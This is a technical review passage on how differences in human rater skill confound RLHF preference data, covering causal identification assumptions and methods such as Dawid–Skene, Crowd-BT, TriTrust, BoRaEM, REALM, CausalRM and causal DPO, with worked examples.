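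The least visible way for skill to become a confounder is through conversations that continue from a rater's earlier choice. In HH-RLHF, the response a worker picked became part of the conversation, and the next comparison followed from it. Suppose the software assigns the opening prompt at random to equal numbers of attentive raters (β = 1) and less attentive ones (β = 0.25), and one opening response is two points better. The attentive raters continue from the better response 88% of the time and the others 62% of the time. Attentive raters then make up 59% of those who judge what follows the better response, but only 24% of those who judge what follows the worse one. The raters act somewhat like demonstrators here, since their choices determine which states appear next.

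In PRISM, the model that a participant rated highest in the opening turn supplies both responses in every later turn. Someone who recognises a strong model will therefore spend the rest of the conversation comparing pairs of its answers. Kirk and colleagues found that such pairs were more alike and received closer scores.

Giving raters the same prompts removes part of the problem, because differences between them then can't come from different questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared opening prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. From the second turn onwards, though, the annotators always wrote the prompts themselves.

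### An experiment with confounded preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the assumptions needed to learn a reward model from such data. The recorded label must be the one this rater would give to this comparison (consistency). The choice of rater must be unrelated to the comparison being judged (unconfoundedness). Every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing (positivity). Under these assumptions, the share of raters who chose a response in the data equals the share who would choose it if someone assigned the comparison to them.

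No dataset could contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with two weaker conditions. A limited set of features, such as correctness and tone, must capture everything about the text that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. If a rater characteristic affects both the prompts and the preferences, the analyst must adjust for it, and every combination must then have some chance of appearing for each kind of rater.

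Their example of medical experts, who ask niche questions and like answers full of jargon, breaks the second assumption. It is also more dangerous than the three-response example because the experts have different tastes, not just a higher β. Suppose experts are a fifth of all users and prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, while other people prefer it 30% of the time. Across all users, the technical answer would win 40% of comparisons. But if experts supply 80% of these comparisons, because they ask most of the questions that produce technical answers, it would win 70%, and confounding would have reversed the order within a single pair. Neither group is necessarily wrong, since an answer that suits a doctor may be useless to a patient.

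Before turning to confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of correlated features. They defined a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on data in which the two were correlated to different degrees. They then tested the models on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. The experiment involved no rater characteristic, so the drop came purely from the overlap between the two features.

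The main experiment used HH-RLHF, which has one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for each set under the other objective, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar control how often the rater's objective matched the type of prompt. At 50% the two were unrelated. At 100% raters who cared about helpfulness judged only requests for help, and those who cared about harmlessness judged only attempts to elicit harm. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the objectives.

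They compared three reward models, all of which received the objective as an input. The base model simply added it to the text's features. The two-headed model extracted one set of features from the text and then scored them separately for each objective. The adversarial model also had a second network that tried to guess the objective from those features, and training rewarded the main network for making this difficult. The aim was to stop it from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. The table shows accuracy on inconsistent examples, where the objective didn't match the type of prompt:

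| Objective matches prompt in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With complete confounding, all three models scored below 55% on examples that didn't match the training data (guessing would give 50%). They scored between 64.1% and 68.4% on examples that did match, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not have revealed the failure. The adversarial model helped most when confounding was strong but incomplete. When confounding was complete, it did slightly worse than the others, since no design can learn how people judge a kind of prompt that those people never see.

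The drop is real but moderate, because even without confounding the models were right only 60% to 64% of the time on these examples. The experiment is also weaker evidence about hidden skill than the paper's title might suggest. It varied people's objectives, and the models were given those objectives, so the failure at 100% came from a lack of overlap and not from a hidden variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real systems seldom observe a user's objective.

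A direct test of skill would have raters of known ability judge two sets of comparisons, one from their own prompts and one assigned at random. Community Alignment already has self-written and shared prompts from the same pool of people, but it would also need an independent measure of how well each person judges.

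## Can rater skill be estimated without knowing the right answers?

An analyst who knew every rater's β could correct the three-item ranking in the previous section. The usual way to measure skill is to include some comparisons with known answers. Without these, the analyst can only judge raters by how well they agree with one another.

### Learning from agreement

Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. Priya and Tom give the same answer 74% of the time, Priya and Lena 58%, and Tom and Lena 56%. Assume that they make mistakes independently, and that each is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

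2 × (share of agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

For the three pairs of people, the left-hand side is 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. One solution, found without any known answers, is that Priya is right 90% of the time, Tom 80% and Lena 60%. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% fit equally well, which would mean all three are usually wrong. More labels wouldn't rule out this second solution.

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates without knowing the right answers. Each annotator gets a table showing how often they give each answer when a particular answer is correct. The analyst starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's, and calculates everyone's error rates from that guess. The analyst then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates, and repeats the two steps until the results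 barely change. Several people must answer each question, because the method relies on comparing their answers.

Crowd-BT, from 2013, brought the idea to comparisons. If d is the difference in reward between two outputs and σ is the logistic function, a rater prefers the first output with probability

q · σ(d) + (1 − q) · σ(−d)

where q is the chance that the rater reports the verdict the Bradley–Terry model would produce, rather than its opposite. The model with rater sensitivity uses σ(β · d) instead. Both can represent good raters, guessers and people who consistently choose the worse output. Negative skill is an old idea, and *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes an earlier labelling model in which annotators with negative expertise give wrong answers on purpose.

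The two formulas differ most on easy comparisons. A rater with q = 0.8 and a rater with β = 0.57 both pick the better output 64% of the time when it is one point better. When it is four points better, the first rater picks it 79% of the time and the second 91%. Crowd-BT is therefore a better fit for raters who sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, while β is a better fit for raters who miss subtle differences.

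*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry judgements and coin tosses. This model is equivalent to Crowd-BT with q no lower than one half, so it can give a rater's verdicts no weight but can't reverse them.

### Alternating between rewards and raters

With comparisons, both the rewards and the values of β are unknown, but either would be easy to estimate if the other were known. Suppose the current reward estimates put one output a point ahead in each of 100 pairs, and a rater picks the higher-reward output 62 times. The value of β that best fits those choices is 0.49. After estimating β this way for every rater, the analyst holds those values fixed, finds the rewards that best explain all the choices, and then re-estimates β using the new rewards.

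Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, instead adjust rewards and raters together in small steps. Their method, TriTrust, changes a rater's β in proportion to

Σ [ y − σ(β · d) ] · d

where the sum runs over that rater's comparisons, d is the current difference in score, and y is 1 if the rater chose the first output and 0 otherwise. If someone picks the higher-scoring output more often than their current β predicts, their β rises. If they keep picking the lower-scoring output, it falls and can become negative, and their labels then count in the opposite direction.

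The procedure is circular because it counts raters as good when they agree with the scores, and it computes the scores mostly from the raters it counts as good. Whether it finds the correct scores depends on which raters judged which items and on its initial estimates.

### What the labels can determine

The choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is enough to separate the two under two conditions, which disregard raters who only guess. First, the comparisons must link all the outputs, directly or through a chain. Second, the raters must also form a linked group, where two raters have a link if both judged the same pair of outputs and those outputs have different rewards. Any two explanations that fit the choice probabilities equally well must then be related by

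r′ = a · r + b and β′ = β / a

for some number b and some a other than zero. The labels therefore fix the rewards up to a shift (b), a scale (the size of a) and a sign (whether a is negative). The shift is harmless, and an analyst can settle the scale by setting the largest β to 1 or −1.

The proof relies on each rater having only one β. Within one rater's comparisons, every reward gap in one explanation must therefore be the same multiple of the corresponding gap in the other. If two raters compare the same pair, their multiples must match on that pair, and so on all their other comparisons. Since shared pairs link all the raters, the same multiple applies to everyone. Adding up the gaps along a chain of comparisons then gives every output's reward.

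The three-item reversal fails the second condition. An attentive rater (β = 1) compared A with B, and an inattentive one (β = 0.25) compared C with B. In a large dataset, the products are 1.00 for A over B and 0.50 for C over B. If the inattentive rater's β were 1, C would be half a point above B and rank below A, but if it were 0.25, C would be two points above B and rank first. Both values fit the labels perfectly, so β can't be found however many labels the two raters supply.

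Suppose the inattentive rater also compares A with B and picks A 56% of the time. The product is then 0.25 for this rater and 1.00 for the attentive one, so the inattentive rater is a quarter as sensitive. C is therefore 0.50 / 0.25 = 2 points above B, and the ranking is correct.

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows each choice probability exactly. If the other two products were already known, an analyst with 100 judgements of the shared pair would correctly rank C above A only a little over three-quarters of the time, because 56% is so close to 50%. With 1,000 judgements, the ranking would almost always be right. In practice, a project would spread the judgements over many shared pairs rather than ask a rater about one pair 1,000 times.

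The second condition is stricter than necessary. Both raters' comparisons must connect the same two outputs, but one rater's can do so indirectly. If the inattentive rater compared C with A instead of A with B, the product would be 0.25. Subtracting this from the 0.50 for C over B gives 0.25 for A over B, so the analyst can again compare the two raters.

A reward model can also connect raters who share no outputs, because it scores all of them from the same features. Hosseini and colleagues rely on this in their experiments but note that their theorem doesn't cover it. The approach should work if raters judge similar material. It wouldn't help if one rater saw only pairs where one output had a useful example and the other didn't, while another rater saw only pairs where one output had a correct calculation and the other didn't.

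### The direction depends on the majority

Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine which direction is right. TriTrust relies on its starting point to choose the direction. Every output starts with a score of zero and every rater with the same positive β, so the first step is close to an ordinary vote. After that, raters who agree with the result gain influence, and those who disagree lose influence or have their labels reversed.

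Hosseini and colleagues tested this with four simulated raters, each of whom judged 256 pairs that no one else saw. Reliable raters had β = 1, guessing raters had β = 0 and adversarial raters had β = −1. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction over 200 runs:

| Raters | Large random starting scores | Starting scores of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
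| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

With ten raters, starting from scores of zero found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, regardless of how many raters were guessing. When there were as many adversarial raters as reliable ones, the result was close to chance. The scores don't have to start at exactly zero. Random starting scores of roughly the size an ordinary neural network begins with also found the right direction in at least 92% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones.

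When the method correctly identifies which raters' answers are reversed, an adversarial rater can be more useful than a guesser. In one simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, the method scored 533 with two reliable raters, two guessers and one adversarial rater. Replacing the adversarial rater with a third guesser lowered the score to 263. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method reached about 85% success with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, while a method that weighted all raters equally stayed near zero.

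These raters were all computer programs that followed the β formula, so they didn't get tired, share a taste for long answers or have areas of expertise. TriTrust also beat a version that used Crowd-BT's formula, by about 950 points to 850 on the walking task, but the comparison favoured TriTrust because the simulated raters followed its formula.

A minority of raters may outweigh a reliable majority if the minority has stronger preferences. In the earlier example, a short response is one point better than a long one. If 40% of raters add three points for length and every comparison is of this kind, the short response wins 49% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts the long one ahead by only 0.05 points.

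Joint estimation would start from that tiny lead and increase it. The best fit in that direction gives the long response a lead of two points, with β = 1 for the raters who like length and β = −0.5 for those who judge quality. The correction turns a trivial error into a large one by reversing the verdicts of the 60% who were right. Real data would be more varied, and pairs in which the better response is also longer would help restore the careful raters' β. A few comparisons with known answers would also show which direction is correct.

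### A guarantee that assumes random assignment

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same β formula but estimates β with a different method, BoRaEM. In each round, BoRaEM replaces the logistic curve with a quadratic approximation. This gives an exact formula for every β when the rewards are fixed, and an exact solution for the rewards when the β values are fixed. BoRaEM also starts from the assumption that raters are mostly reliable, setting every β to 0.8.

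Shejole and colleagues prove that each round improves the fit to the labels and that the procedure converges. They also show that, under further conditions, each round's solution is close to the best one available in that round. These results do not prove that the final β values are correct.

The proof assumes that the rater and the two items in each comparison are drawn independently, with every rater and every item equally likely. Routing by skill violates this assumption. In the three-item reversal, for example, each rater judges only one pair. So the guarantee doesn't apply when skill is a confounder, which is when an analyst would most want to know β.

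The other conditions are also demanding. The result holds only when rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, a rater with β = 1 would prefer the best item to the worst only 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of raters times the number of items.

BoRaEM can still work when these conditions fail, and Shejole and colleagues tested it on two sets of human judgements. In one, 4,091 people made about 250,000 comparisons of 9,150 photographs of faces, saying which person looked older. In the other, 624 people compared the reading difficulty of 472 passages. Each figure below is the share of pairs that a method ranked correctly:

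| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Estimating skill made almost no difference for the faces, perhaps because the dataset's collectors had already removed careless workers using easy comparisons with known answers. It helped a little more with the passages, where Crowd-BT did slightly better than BoRaEM. The benefit was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, who guessed, always chose the same side or reversed their answers. Ordinary Bradley–Terry rankings got much worse as spammers rose to 44% of the pool, but BoRaEM's did not.

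Estimating β for each rater can also make results worse. In simulations with no adversarial raters and only a few comparisons per person, the ordinary model did better because the extra parameters mostly fitted noise. A project with thousands of occasional raters might get better results by treating them all alike.

### Learning from one label per question

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) adapts ILEED, which estimates demonstrators' expertise, to language models that learn from labelled questions. The language model's prediction replaces ILEED's best policy, and expertise again runs from 0 (guessing) to 1. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, REALM can use data with only one label per question, because the language model connects similar questions.

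Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real labels for whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks. They kept the 150 annotators who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy and ordinary training 84.7%. With all the available labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method followed by ordinary training and 84.9% for a majority vote. Training on the reference answers gave 96.3%.

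Choosing the best and worst annotators made skill vary more than it does in most pools. REALM did no better than ordinary training on an emotion dataset labelled by trained annotators of similar skill.

In one of the simulated experiments, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, each question has only two answers, so the two bad annotators were in effect adversarial, and they were in the majority. Ordinary training left the largest model with 26% accuracy, but REALM surprisingly reached 76%, close to the 78% from training on correct labels.

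TriTrust would probably have followed the majority here. REALM probably succeeded because its language model had already learned enough about the physical world for its predictions to agree with the reliable annotator's labels. The smallest model, which scored only 53% even with correct labels, gained one point from REALM. The advantage also depended on how quickly the expertise estimates were updated. When Ghiasvand and colleagues slowed these updates, the medium-sized model's accuracy on PIQA fell from 66% to 41%, because it learned the bad labels first.

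REALM's estimates of expertise were least accurate on PIQA, which offers two answer choices per question. It put the reliable annotator's expertise at 0.28, although that person was right 90% of the time. On the four tests with more than two choices, its estimates for reliable annotators were between 0.81 and 0.99. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that guessing is harder to tell from knowing when a guess is right half the time.

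This is a serious limitation for preference data, where each label is a choice between two responses. REALM still ranked the annotators correctly on PIQA, so its estimates might be good enough for deciding which annotators to trust more, but they would be a poor basis for rescaling reward gaps. A reward model may also lack the advantage REALM depended on, because its scoring layer starts untrained and its initial scores don't indicate which response is better.

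### Skill that varies by topic

A single β represents a rater who is excellent at checking code and poor at judging poetry as mediocre at both. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* describes older methods that estimate expertise separately for each annotator and topic. *The Expertise Problem* lets β depend on the two items being compared and tests this with four simulated raters who each specialise in different situations.

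The learner scored 259 on a walking task when it picked raters at random and 890 when it sent each comparison to the rater with the highest β. On a pole-balancing task, the score rose from 396 to 756, though results varied a lot between runs. Some comparisons fell outside every rater's specialism, and choosing more similar pairs to avoid them helped with walking but not with balancing. These scores show how much knowing β helps, but the learner received the β values and didn't have to estimate them.

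According to Hosseini and colleagues, a 2025 method from Czempin and colleagues learns the reward and each annotator's expertise together, and lets expertise vary with the situation. The method doesn't allow negative expertise. It still needs some right answers, because it uses a small set of trusted labels to decide which version of the trained model to keep.

REALM can also estimate each annotator's expertise separately for each task. In one simulation, each of three annotators was reliable on a different one of three question sets. The largest model scored 61.4%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training and 64.8% for training on correct labels. The method was told which set each question came from. For ordinary conversations, someone would have to define the topics first.

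Rater skill is harder to identify when it varies by topic. If every rater's β can differ freely between science and poetry, the theorem applies to each topic separately, and each topic has its own unknown scale and sign. For example, doubling everyone's β for science and halving the reward gaps between science answers would leave the labels unchanged. The analyst could rank answers within science but couldn't tell whether a typical science error matters more than a typical flaw in a poem. Assuming that at least one rater has the same β for both topics would connect the scales, but the analyst can't confirm that assumption from the labels.

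### When disagreement isn't a lack of skill

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of competence. In Aczel and colleagues' method, a rater's quality score rises when their choices match the model's current ranking. But people may disagree because they want different things, and a consistent minority can look just like a group of bad raters.

In the earlier example, experts are a fifth of users and prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. Under random assignment, TriTrust's result would match the majority preference. The best fit gives the plain answer a lead of 1.39 points, with β = −1 for experts and β = 0.61 for everyone else. An expert's vote for the technical answer would then count in favour of the plain one, with more weight than a layperson's vote. Methods that don't allow negative skill would give the experts'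 votes no weight.

Ghiasvand and colleagues reply that REALM is for questions with a right answer, where the aim is to recover that answer rather than describe the annotators. This defence is reasonable for questions about physics or medicine, but less convincing for toxicity, which they describe as subjective and also use to test their method. They cite two alternatives for subjective tasks. One trains a model to predict each annotator's labels separately, and the other lets developers choose a "jury" of annotators whose views the system should reflect.

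Such alternatives may need richer data than ordinary preference labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that choices between two responses can't reveal how preferences vary among hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Asking people the same question again would help to distinguish dissenters from guessers, because guessers often contradict themselves, but it wouldn't distinguish dissenters from people who are consistently mistaken.

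Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should first decide whether annotators are there to apply the developers' own judgement to new cases, to provide evidence, or to exercise authority on behalf of the public. Agreement between annotators is a fair test if they are applying the developers' standards or providing evidence about facts. It is not a fair test if they are showing what a community prefers or deciding on its behalf, since a representative group should disagree wherever the public does.

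The purpose also affects how to combine the labels. If annotators are applying the developers' standards, a developer can treat disagreement as noise. But if annotators represent the public, there may be reasons to give a minority group extra weight, whereas a skill estimate based on agreement would give it less.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and handling each according to its purpose. In the technical answer example, raters could say whether each response is medically correct and, separately, which one they would rather receive. Estimating skill from agreement makes sense for the first question, unless the raters share a misconception. An expert who prefers jargon when answering the second question isn't making a mistake.

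## Which adjustments carry over to real rater pools?

Whether the adjustments for demonstrators help with raters depends on how much raters differ, whether skill affects what they judge, and whether several people judge the same comparisons. Real datasets vary on all three.

### How much raters disagree

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs (counting a tie as a verdict) and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a smaller dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar cases.

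Chance alone could produce this apparent difference in skill. Suppose that all raters, expert or not, pick the better response 82% of the time and never declare a tie. When two experts agree and two crowdworkers agree, the two groups will still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Real experts contradict each other even more than that, since the two who rated each pair of responses in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of all pairs. Because only two experts rated each pair of responses, the dataset can't show how often one pair of experts would contradict another.

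Better evidence that the two groups differ comes from Jha, who had three language models judge a sample of the same pairs. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. That gap would be unlikely if the groups were interchangeable, but it doesn't show which group was right.

The six models in MultiPref ranked the same whether experts or crowd workers judged them. Jha estimates that the choice of group would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time, because their scores would be closer together. Jha also expects disagreement between the groups to affect reward models, but didn't test this. A reward model averages over similar comparisons, so random disagreement should mostly cancel out and systematic differences should remain. Training one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd's would show how large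 those differences are, and MultiPref already contains both sets of labels.

The closest experiment used simulated robots. *PrefMoE* (2026) kept the number of labelled pairs fixed and raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100. Policies trained with ordinary reward models got worse, while a reward model made of several specialised networks was almost unaffected. This suggests that a single reward model works less well when people judge by different criteria, which isn't quite the same as differing in skill.

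### Inconsistent raters aren't necessarily unskilled

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked whether raters contradict themselves in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted a rater as inconsistent if the rater's scores for two similar items were at least 15 points apart. Raters were inconsistent in 20% of the cases examined in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

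Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, though the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

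The result shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the remaining labels are more accurate, because there are no correct harm ratings to check them against. Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates every prompt 100 counts as consistent and also raises the average for consistent raters.

Inconsistent ratings are a sign of noise, but skill also includes judging by the right standard. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". If the developer meant something else, this rater is wrong every time and still passes every consistency check. Conversely, a person who scores greetings at random may be an excellent judge of medical answers. The researchers examined 44 cases in which people gave very different scores to identical exchanges,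 and judged that in 25 of them the rater probably had no real preference.

Background questionnaires wouldn't identify inconsistent raters, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Some people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

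### Who judges what

Coyne points out that developers differ widely in how they choose raters and check their work. Developers often assign difficult material to raters by skill, as with HelpSteer3's separate groups of specialists. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a project that relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts.

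HelpSteer3 has three to five people judge every comparison, which should make it possible to compare raters, but Wang and colleagues keep only the three verdicts that agree most. If five raters score a pair −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response, the procedure keeps the first three and records −2. If the other two raters had noticed a bug that everyone else missed, this would discard their votes and the evidence that they are better judges. The filter also contributes to the dataset's high agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

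Jha tried to compare groups of raters in PRISM and in HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, but couldn't. PRISM has only one rater per conversation, and HelpSteer2 provides combined scores that aren't linked to individual raters.

### The adjustments one by one

For raters, the action is the comparison they receive (a prompt and two responses), and the result is their recorded choice. The propensity is the chance that a rater with a given level of skill receives that comparison. These definitions apply to every method in the table.

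| Adjustment | How it deals with the propensity | Where its assumptions hold | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratification | Doesn't need it, but needs the mix of raters in the pool | Known raters, with every group judging every kind of comparison | Strict routing by subject |
| Propensity weighting | Uses it directly | Software assigns work with recorded probabilities | Raters write their own prompts |
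| Instruments | Shifts it at random | Random suggestions about what to judge | The rater's identity is the instrument |
| Bounds | Assumes a limit, Γ, on how much it varies | Single comparisons with mild differences in assignment | Strong routing, or errors that everyone shares |
| Clustering | Estimates it for each inferred group | Many labels per rater and a few distinct groups | Short records, or groups that differ in taste |
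| Proxies | Replaces it with two traces of skill | Test scores and answers to check questions | Traces that measure a different skill |

Stratification is the simplest adjustment to carry over if the dataset identifies its raters. *PEBS* (2026) uses stable identifiers to calibrate the reward model separately for each rater, and pulls uncertain estimates towards those for the rest of the pool. This kind of calibration cannot show how general raters would judge code if they never see any.

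Whether to average across strata depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. The delivery firm had good reason to want the average driver's success rate, because those drivers would be making the trips. But a developer seldom wants the average rater's opinion on whether a medical answer is correct. Once the analyst knows which raters judge well, following them or dividing each inferred gap by the rater's β makes more sense than averaging over everyone. Averaging is more suitable when the raters represent the public.

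Propensity weighting works better for raters in one respect, because the developer's software often assigns items to raters and can record the probability of each assignment. This advantage disappears when people write their own prompts, because nobody knows how likely a particular person was to ask a particular question.

A rater's identity is an even worse instrument than a driver's, because the outcome is the rater's own judgement. A developer could instead invite a random half of users to ask about medicine, and use the invitation as an instrument to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the kind of person who usually chooses it. If the developer's software can assign comparisons at random, the developer doesn't need an instrument.

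One of the worst problems with bounds is that uncertainty multiplies over many steps. Comparisons avoid this because each is a single decision, except when a conversation continues from the rater's earlier choices. The bounds can still be very wide. In the earlier example, experts were a fifth of users but supplied 80% of the comparisons between technical and plain answers, so the technical answer won 70% of the time instead of 40%. If such comparisons are a small part of everyone's activity, the true Γ is 4, and the bounds run from 17.5% to 92.5%. A Γ of about 1.7 is enough to make it uncertain which answer wins.

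Clustering raters requires many labels from each one. HelpSteer3 averages roughly 20 to 30 labels per rater, based on its size and its more than 6,400 raters, and PRISM has about five conversations per person. Regular crowdworkers may produce thousands of labels each, but their clusters are hard to interpret. Two clusters could separate good judges from bad ones, or people who like short answers from people who like long ones.

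Proxies look more promising for raters than for drivers. Suppose a developer assigns work based on an entrance test and also hides a few check questions in the work. The test score can be the proxy that influences assignment, and accuracy on the check questions can be the other proxy. Everyone must get the same check questions, because specialists given harder ones would look less skilled. But if the developer already trusts the answers to the check questions, estimating each rater's accuracy directly from those questions is simpler.

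### Why weighting can't correct a label

In the earlier example, an attentive rater (β = 1) and an inattentive one (β = 0.25) judge three responses with true rewards of B = 0, A = 1 and C = 2. If the attentive rater supplies 80% of the labels comparing A with B but only 20% of those comparing C with B, a reward model that assumes β = 1 for both raters would score A at 0.83 and C at 0.73, wrongly ranking A higher.

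Weighting the labels to imitate an even split between the two raters corrects the order. For A and B, each of the attentive rater's labels counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each of the inattentive rater's counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. With the weights swapped for C and B, the scores become 0.60 and 1.11, as they would have been under random assignment. They are still only about half the true scores because the inattentive rater's labels are as noisy as before.

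Systematic error is worse. In the earlier example about length, raters who judge only quality choose the better, shorter response 73% of the time, while those who also reward length choose it 12% of the time. Suppose the two groups are the same size, but those who reward length supply 80% of the labels. The short response then wins 24% of comparisons in the data. Perfect weighting raises this to 43%, the same as if each group had supplied half the labels, but the long response still wins most comparisons.

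An assignment weight changes how much a label counts but doesn't change the label. If every rater in the pool makes the same mistake, the weighted average still contains that mistake.

### CausalRM

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two problems separately. Its method trains reward models on user reactions such as clicks, copies and upvotes. These reactions contain errors, and people are more likely to react to responses they feel strongly about.

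CausalRM handles label errors by modeling how a true preference turns into a wrong label and changing the training loss to compensate. It handles selective feedback by estimating the chance that a response will receive feedback and weighting each label by the inverse of that chance. If users react to 40% of factual answers and 5% of chatty ones, a reaction to a factual answer counts 2.5 times and a reaction to a chatty one 20 times.

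Wang, Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train language models and report improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests. These gains are large, but they concern noise and selective feedback rather than differences in rater skill.

The propensity in CausalRM depends on the response, not the rater, so it can't correct for the mix of people who rate it. Suppose a fifth of the readers of a science answer are experts, and 40% of the experts rate it, compared with 5% of everyone else. Then 12% of readers rate it, and two-thirds of the ratings come from experts. Dividing every rating by 0.12 leaves the experts' share unchanged. Dividing the experts' ratings by 0.40 and the others' by 0.05 would restore the true mix of readers, but the system would have to know which users are experts.

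*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a related paper by some of the same researchers, handles cases where the only signal is that someone copied a response. Users copy a response only if they like it and also act on it, so a copying rate of 30% could mean that 60% liked it and half of those copied it, or that 50% liked it and 60% of those copied it. The method estimates both probabilities from features of the prompt and response. The researchers simulated users' willingness to act, and their set-up doesn't identify raters.

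### Causal Direct Preference Optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on preference pairs directly. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to add stratification to this procedure. Their target is

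p(a₁ preferred | do(x, a₁, a₂)) = Σᵤ p(a₁ preferred | x, a₁, a₂, u) · p(u)

where u is a recorded confounder. In HH-RLHF, u is whether the task was about helpfulness or harmlessness. In a dataset of Reddit posts, it is which of 18 communities the post came from. The paper mentions expertise as a possible source of bias, but the experiments don't include it.

The formula is the same kind of adjustment that gave the correct values for the delivery firm, but the published algorithm doesn't seem to implement it. For each preference pair, the algorithm inserts several values of u into the prompt, regardless of the pair's real value, and trains on the same recorded winner each time. With enough data and a flexible model, the best prediction for every value of u is therefore the pooled preference, and so is the average of those predictions. The same thing would happen if we copied every delivery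 trip and labeled one copy "expert" and the other "novice". Both groups, and their average, would show an 84% success rate for the shortcut.

Using each pair's real value would expose another problem, the lack of overlap between settings. Helpfulness and harmlessness tasks have different prompts, and each Reddit post appears in only one community, so the data don't show how people would have judged the same comparison in another setting.

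On the Reddit data, the new method matched the recorded preference 64% to 65% of the time with three small language models, compared with 59% to 61% for ordinary DPO. On HH-RLHF, it scored 58% to 63%, and ordinary DPO scored 57% to 60%. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs. If so, each figure has a standard error of about three points, and the smaller gains could easily be chance. When another language model judged the trained models' responses, the new method beat ordinary DPO in five of six cases, though usually by two points or less.

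These tests can't show that the method removed confounding, because the test pairs came from the same sources as the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment showed that a model can do well on such pairs and still fail on others. The gains might instead come from training on several versions of each prompt. Even a correct version of the method would assume that the dataset records every confounder, so it could adjust for skill only if someone had measured it.

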